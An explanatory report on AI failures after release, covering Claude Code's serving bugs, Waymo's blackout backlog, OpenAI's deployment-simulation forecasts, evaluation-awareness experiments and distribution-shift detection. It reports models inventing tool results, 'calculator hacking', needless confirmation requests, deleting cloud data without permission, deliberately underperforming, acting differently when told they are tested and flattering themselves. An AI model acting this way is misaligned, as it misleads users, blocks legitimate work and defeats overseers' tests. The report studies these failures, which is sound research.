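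About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

Another fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Before picking a token, the software used a fast approximate method to find the most likely candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, and the most likely token could disappear from the list. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared. Engineers exposed the bug in August when they removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it.

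The remaining fault came from a misconfigured server that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might get a reply with a Thai word in the middle.

Anthropic's routine tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. The test scores were also noisy. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers, failing all eight would lower the score by less than a point.

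The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which seemed ordinary.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. None of the faults involved new weights. No one could have predicted them by measuring the stability of Claude's activations on a correctly configured server.

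### Cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. These staff give advice but do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

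Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It also reports that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slowed replies. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure when it had fewer cars, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can handle 60 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly when 50 arrive each minute. When 90 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 600 requests, so a car that joins it will wait ten minutes. The blackout caused many cars to send requests at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because the wait depends on how many other cars are sending requests at the same time.

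In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline that fits this explanation. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited for replies, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

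Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and at least 63 ended with someone having to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

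### What the delays did to the city

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city officials identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already in the road. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

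The emergency staff who needed the cars moved also had to wait. They spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. The city therefore had trouble getting the cars removed at the same time as the cars had trouble getting remote help.

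SFMTA says the city's records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most did not involve driverless cars. The records probably also miss many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

### Driving skill and its fallback

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support this view, although Waymo supplied the number and it doesn't show how many crossings needed help. The cars could handle the unfamiliar junctions, at least when a person replied promptly, but the system that provided the replies was overloaded.

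However, the car's own software also decided to wait in a traffic lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what a car does while it waits is part of its automated driving. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than a car that can always reach a safe state on its own. By that standard, a car must be able to cross a junction correctly and also have a safe way to behave when no one answers.

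Smith also suggested that poor handling of the queue could have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Some Waymo cars were blocking others. If staff answer a car at the back of a jam first, it still can't move, so the order of replies matters as well as their number. This was speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to test it.

### Later fixes and official responses

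By January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so that they request confirmation less often. This reduces the load on staff without adding more of them, but it relies more on the cars' own decisions at dark junctions.

Waymo apologised at the March hearing and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say how many remote staff it had for each car, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge would cause another backlog.

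The city asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, instead covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airport access. In July, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) had reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

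Waymo's cars were also involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies. Marking a region as blacked out can reduce requests about dark signals, but it would do little to help cars stuck in a holiday crowd.

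## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Some failures of language models are discovered only after release, as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars was. In 2026, OpenAI had its new models continue real conversations that users had begun with older ones, to try to forecast how often the new models would misbehave. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. But for the newest model in the study, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

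### Why a good score can mislead

Developers mostly write tests for failures they already know about, so the tests can miss a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI, which now calls this calculator hacking, was not tracking the behaviour when it released the model.

The prompts in a test may also be unlike the ones users usually send. One of OpenAI's regular safety tests uses difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5 gave disallowed responses to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, puts the figure for ordinary conversations at about 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower. Difficult prompts help find weaknesses, but they don't show how often users will run into those weaknesses.

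A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, its score will overstate how well it will behave after release.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce all three problems. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, keep each conversation up to that message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the researchers run the same checks on its real conversations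 and compare the rates with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All were from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of the service's use. It also used the same checker before and after release, so comparing the two can miss some of the checker's mistakes. If the checker missed half of all lies in both settings, the forecasts would still look accurate.

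Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used scores on the difficult-prompt tests, which covered nine of the 20 categories. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Large changes

In the nine categories with difficult-prompt tests, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult-prompt tests correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

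Three of the difficult-prompt tests' six misses were on extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten cases and the difficult-prompt tests in seven. Counting changes of every size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

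The 92% figure also depends on selecting the large changes after release. Before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. In the nine comparable categories, it predicted about a dozen changes of at least 1.5-fold and got the direction wrong in two, which is still a useful record, though a small one.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across three new models and 20 categories. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred replies in 100,000, and over such a wide range forecasts can be off by a factor of two and still correlate strongly with the actual rates. For a similar reason, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones when the models vary widely. The typical error is more informative than the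 correlation. The median was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

### No overall gain over the old rates

The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
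| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the hacking tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of three.

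To compare the methods across categories, Williams and colleagues calculated a loss for each forecast:

loss = −θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)

where p is the forecast rate and θ the actual one. The loss is smallest when p equals θ. Because θ multiplies ln p, being wrong by a given factor costs more when the misbehaviour is common. The simulation did better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its large gain on false claims about tools was almost exactly cancelled out by its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

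The simulation predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The simulation would therefore be most useful to a developer who already knew which rates were about to change.

It also estimated rates better than the difficult-prompt tests in six of nine categories. This result is less certain than it looks because the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Some of the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 also came after its release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

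### Changed conversations and imperfect copies

A forecast can fail because users start to have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the software and tools around it. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, using the openings of GPT-5.4's own conversations. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

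forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulated environment, so the ratio of the forecast to the replay rate reflects only the change in conversations. The replay and the actual rate use the same kind of conversations, so the ratio of the replay rate to the actual rate reflects only how imperfectly the simulation copies the real environment. If the forecast is 4, the replay rate 8 and the actual rate 40, the change in conversations lowers the forecast by a factor of two and the imperfect simulation lowers it by a factor of five, so the forecast is ten times too low. The two errors can also cancel out.

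The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. Tools are harder to copy because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as what a web page contained that day. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so a poor copy could easily distort it. Agents' refusals can be just as sensitive to the setup, since the format of the tool specifications alone can weaken them.

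The effect of changed conversations may not stay small. The models in the study were released within months of one another and used for similar tasks, but users could make different requests of a model with very different abilities. Even while a single model was in use, rates drifted from week to week, often by more than they changed between models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although some of the drift could be due to changes OpenAI made to its system prompts during this time.

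The simulation also replaces only one reply, so everything earlier in the conversation comes from the older model. It could therefore miss failures that build on a model's own earlier replies, as Gemma's outbursts of frustration did. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments, but the result might differ for a model with Gemma's weakness.

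OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Finding such failures still requires prompts designed to provoke them.

### Simulating agents

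Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at that point, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

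OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied this method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because these tasks differ from outside customers' requests, OpenAI treats the results as evidence more about risk inside the company than about the public service.

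### A version with public data

Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

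Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps reveal deception. For deceptive and similar behaviour, the average error was a factor of 3.1 when the checker could not see the reasoning and 2.5 when it could, a difference that could be due to chance. These results cover only OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how well conversations with ChatGPT would predict the behaviour of another company's model.

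### How easily models recognise tests

GPT-5.2 could also usually tell traditional tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed it records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, including ones OpenAI had never published. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It seems to have identified many of the tests by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

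A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

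A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A developer who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen from one model to the next.

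Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal direction that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of test awareness, and models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that looked most test-like internally than on others.

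Such a direction may partly detect format, because the test prompts included school mathematics problems while the ordinary ones came from WildChat. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection in open models becomes much less accurate when experimenters vary the format and the context separately.

### One sentence about testing

Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if recognition changes its behaviour. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of telling models that they are being tested. In the experiment, 20 models played a country's leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high, which gives 32 scenarios. Each model rated each scenario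 ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for 12,800 ratings in total.

The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell by at least 5.4 points, the drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, which means it answered zero almost every time, whatever the scenario.

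The sentence also changed which factors mattered. The table shows how much the ratings changed when each factor went from low to high, in standard deviations of each model's ratings in the same condition. This unit adjusts for the narrower range of ratings when the sentence was included.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
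| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, success was the most important factor for 17 models and civilian victims for three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models and success for eight. The ranking changed mainly because success lost influence. The small rise in the influence of civilian victims could be due to chance. A tester therefore couldn't recover the models' usual judgments by adding 13 points to every rating.

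The experiment doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. A model can tell from the added sentence what kind of answer the tester is looking for, so giving that answer could be ordinary helpfulness. The design also doesn't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values".

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, compared several notices to separate such effects. They sent harmful and harmless requests to four open models in English and five Indian languages. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 2.5 percentage points when the notice said that responses were logged to improve the service, by 7.1 points when it said that a safety team would review the logs, and by 13.8 points when it announced a formal safety test. Being told that safety is the subject therefore seems to affect the models more than being watched. The formal test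 notice raised refusals of harmless requests by only 3.9 points, so the models had not simply begun to refuse everything.

A change that makes models look safer can also make them worse in other ways. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were being evaluated distorted information less and took fewer risky shortcuts, but were also slightly more likely to underperform on purpose.

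### Evidence that awareness matters little

Other studies find much smaller effects. Garg and colleagues cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that compliance differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. They also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who conclude that awareness has a limited effect on behaviour when models mention it in their reasoning.

These results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Chupilkin and Garg's group told models about the test and its purpose, while Knecht and colleagues looked at cases where the model itself raised the possibility of a test. Models that react strongly when told about a test won't necessarily react as strongly when they only suspect one. Most real tests are unannounced, so results from announced tests probably overstate the usual distortion.

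*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some cases, this made harmful actions more likely. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's report of a similar, moderate increase for Claude Opus 4.6. Steering gives better evidence than adding a notice to the prompt, because the model reads the same text each time. But steering can have side effects, which might explain some of the increase.

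Test awareness makes GPT-6 Astra's results hard to interpret. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does not explain its better record, though unexpressed awareness still could. According to Transformer, the outside tester Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

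Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model that believes it is in a toy environment may be careless with files it would protect in real work.

### Asking the model

If tests can't cover every situation, a developer might ask the model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such predictions are in nine models from six developers, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine sets of behavioural tests. In one, a user objects to a model's correct answers in various subjects, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in. The model then predicts this rate for each subject. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model had correctly ranked the subjects by how often it gives in.

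When models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour averaged just 0.04 across the tests. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. With the same questions, a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour about equally well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. The predictions seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how they differ from one another.

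Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones did. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

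Blandfort and Pawar also observed each model in newly written scenarios that resembled the tests. Behaviour in these scenarios predicted the test results poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14, although the correlation reached 0.56 for harmful actions by agents. A scenario can apparently resemble a test in its description and still produce different behaviour, which is a good reason to start from real conversations.

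The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models in the same situations, with a correlation of 0.53. It worked well where models failed in the same places, reaching 0.83 on a test of knowledge. The correlation was −0.09 on one test of whether agents follow an organisation's policies, where models differed much more.

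## Can a loss of stability be noticed or prevented in use?

A developer can often estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data by checking how often several models give the same answers. These estimates tend to fail when the models rely on the same misleading cue, and methods that flag individual inputs have a similar weakness. Some kinds of training make models more stable but can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a small test set can make a fix look much better than it is.

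### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, a developer usually has plenty of new inputs but few correct answers to score the model against. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. Where accuracy on unfamiliar inputs followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar ones, as in most of Miller and colleagues' tests, agreement followed nearly the same line. On satellite images, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

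The forecast takes three steps:

1. The developer runs several networks on familiar and new inputs, and records how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. After stretching these figures with the probit function, the developer fits a line through them.
3. The developer measures a network's accuracy on labelled familiar data and uses the line to convert it into a forecast for the new data.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar images and 78% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 63%. The probit scores fall from 1.28 to 0.78 for the first pair and from 0.84 to 0.34 for the second, so the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and lowers every score by 0.5. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images, the same line predicts 87% accuracy on new ones.

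A refined version also uses how often the network agrees with each of the others. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the satellite images and 2.1 for ImageNet-V2. Instead of training many networks, the developer can use copies saved during a single training run, though the average error on ImageNet-V2 was then 3.6 points.

The method also gives some warning when it fails, because the agreement figures scatter instead of forming a line. On images of tumour tissue from a new hospital, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and the average error rose to 5.5 points. A rival method was off by 11.9 points on the same images. It sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of familiar inputs above it matches the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new inputs above the cut-off to estimate accuracy on them.

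Checking whether networks agree can't catch every failure. Under a pure concept shift, the networks agree exactly as often as before, so the forecast stays the same. Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, two classifiers that tell cows from camels by the background will both call a cow on a beach a camel.

### Forecasts that rank models backwards

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of forecasting a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the models' true accuracy. A score of 1 means the method ranked the models in the right order, and −1 means the reverse order.

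The table gives some of the results for three methods. The method in the last column groups inputs by the class the model assigns them, then measures how far each group's average representation is from the overall average.

| Unfamiliar data | Agreement | Confidence cut-off | Distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial damage | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
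| Wildlife from new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.85 |
| Faces, blond men only | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-rays, one group of patients | −0.53 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial damage, such as noise and blur, but generally fail on natural shifts. This slightly understates the performance of agreement, which passed their threshold of 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets. However, a method can rank models well and still estimate their accuracy poorly.

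Most methods did badly when tested only on the group that a misleading cue hurts most. In the face photographs used for training, most blond people were women, so the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. A narrow test set alone doesn't seem to cause these poor results. When Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one category of picture at a time, without a strong misleading cue, the average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

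The distance between classes, an internal measure, worked well on the tumour and X-ray images, where agreement ranked the models backwards. On the online comments, the internal measure ranked them in nearly reverse order. A developer without labels couldn't tell from the forecasts alone which measure to trust.

### Spotting a single unfamiliar input

A user can't tell from a forecast for a whole dataset whether to trust a single answer. The simplest warning sign is low confidence, meaning the model gives its chosen answer a low probability. But a model can also be confident in a wrong answer, because it relied on a shortcut or gave a default answer too high a probability.

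Another approach measures how many standard deviations an input's activation lies from the average for familiar inputs. Suppose the first number of a two-number activation averages 5 on familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input at (8, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the average. An input at (5, 0.5) is closer in straight-line distance but five standard deviations away, so it is the one that should set off an alarm.

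An activation's distance from typical ones measures how unfamiliar the input is, but a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly or fail on one whose activation looks ordinary. In Shi and colleagues' classification tests, for example, the standard detectors were little better than chance at recognising restructured programs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured the dispersion of groups of inputs, which is the average cosine distance between every pair of representations in a group. They sorted questions by whether a Llama model answered them correctly, then drew groups of 100 with a chosen share of correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, dispersion rose steadily from 0.080 in groups where every answer was wrong to 0.140 where every answer was right. The perplexity of the questions hardly changed.

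Dispersion also rose with accuracy on three very different datasets, though only from 0.693 to 0.711 on one that tests instruction following. On that dataset, even the groups with no correct answers had about five times the dispersion of MMLU's best groups, so a cut-off from one dataset would be useless on the other. A developer would have to label part of each new dataset to calibrate the measure. With labels for 30% of MMLU, Li and colleagues estimated accuracy on groups from the rest with an average error of 1.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the model.

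Dispersion is a property of a group, so it can't be used to flag a single input. Subject matter may also explain part of the result. If a model's errors cluster in a few subjects, the questions in a wrongly answered group will be more alike, and that alone will lower the group's dispersion.

### False alarms and misses

Someone has to choose the cut-off at which any such score raises an alarm. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Its alarm scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 on the inputs it handles correctly and 2 on the inputs it fails on, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. This is a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.92.

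| Cut-off | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 13 |

Because failures are rare, about four in five alarms are false even with a cut-off of 2. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, 2 is the best of these cut-offs, with misses and false alarms equivalent to 500 + 225 = 725 false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad, a cut-off of 1 is better than 2, with a total of 2,371 compared with 2,725.

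A shift can upset this balance without making the model less accurate. If new lighting raises the score of every correctly handled input by 1, a cut-off of 2 produces 1,571 false alarms instead of 225. The people reviewing the alarms could then fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did during the blackout.

After an alarm, a system can abstain, ask for help or switch to a fallback. A medical classifier can leave a scan to a doctor, and a language model can ask the user for a missing detail. A fallback is useful only if the shift that triggered the alarm doesn't break it too, so a second network trained on the same data may be a poor choice.

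A weather service could switch to a physics-based forecast when a storm might be stronger than any in the training data, but it would need something other than the AI forecast to trigger the switch. Sun and colleagues' networks, trained without strong storms, almost never forecast an extreme one, so an alarm based on their forecasts would almost never have gone off.

### Broader training data

Activation capping and preference training can make an assistant's character more stable, but a classifier that relies on the wrong feature usually needs different training data. In Taori and colleagues' tests, larger and more diverse training sets improved effective robustness slightly.

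More varied training data can help, as the cow and camel classifier illustrates. It gave background four times the weight of shape. If a quarter of its training photographs instead showed cows on sand or camels on grass, background would be a less reliable clue, and a least-squares fit would give it only half the weight of shape. Accuracy would rise from 9% to 69% on reversed backgrounds but fall from 98.7% to 93% on matching ones.

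### Fine-tuning that distorts useful features

Developers often take a network already trained on a broad collection of data and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of fine-tuning across ten shifts from familiar to unfamiliar data. Training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 83% on familiar data and 66% on unfamiliar data, while updating all the weights gave 85% and 59%.

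Their explanation applies even to a network with three weights. Suppose the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂. The pretrained network computes the feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by v. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the last layer gives v = 20/3, which makes the output correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning starts with v at 0 and adjusts all three weights in tiny steps. The weight on x₁ rises from 3 to 5 while v rises to 4, which gives the correct 20x₁. The weight on x₂ stays at 3 because nothing in the data causes it to change. The final output is 20x₁ + 12x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0.

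Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Fine-tuning changed the representations of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and the last layer adapted to the changed representations. The last layer then no longer suited the unfamiliar inputs, partly because their representations had stayed more stable.

Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the weights. In the small example, the output is already correct on the fine-tuning data after the first stage, so the second stage changes nothing. In the experiments, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, representations changed 10 to 100 times less, and accuracy was about 1 point higher on familiar data and 10 points higher on unfamiliar data. The order matters less when the new data closely resemble the old, or when the pretrained features are poor. In those cases, ordinary fine-tuning can beat training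 only the last layer, even on unfamiliar data.

Another remedy is to average each weight's values before and after fine-tuning. In the small example, the network with only its last layer trained has v = 20/3 and feature weights of 3 and 3, and the fully fine-tuned one has v = 4 and feature weights of 5 and 3. Averaging the two gives v = 5.33 and the feature 4x₁ + 3x₂, so the output is 21.3x₁ + 16x₂. This recovers half of the lost response to x₂ but adds a small error on x₁. Weights interact in more complicated ways in a deep network, so a developer would have to test several mixtures of the two sets of weights.

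### Practice with misleading cues

Models that take both images and text also follow misleading cues. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cues from questions GPT-4o answered wrongly. To check that a cue caused the error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept a cue only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without it.

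None of the 15 models tested beat random guessing on the original images. This exaggerates the weakness, because GPT-4o had got every image wrong. On the generated images with the cues, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary images.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

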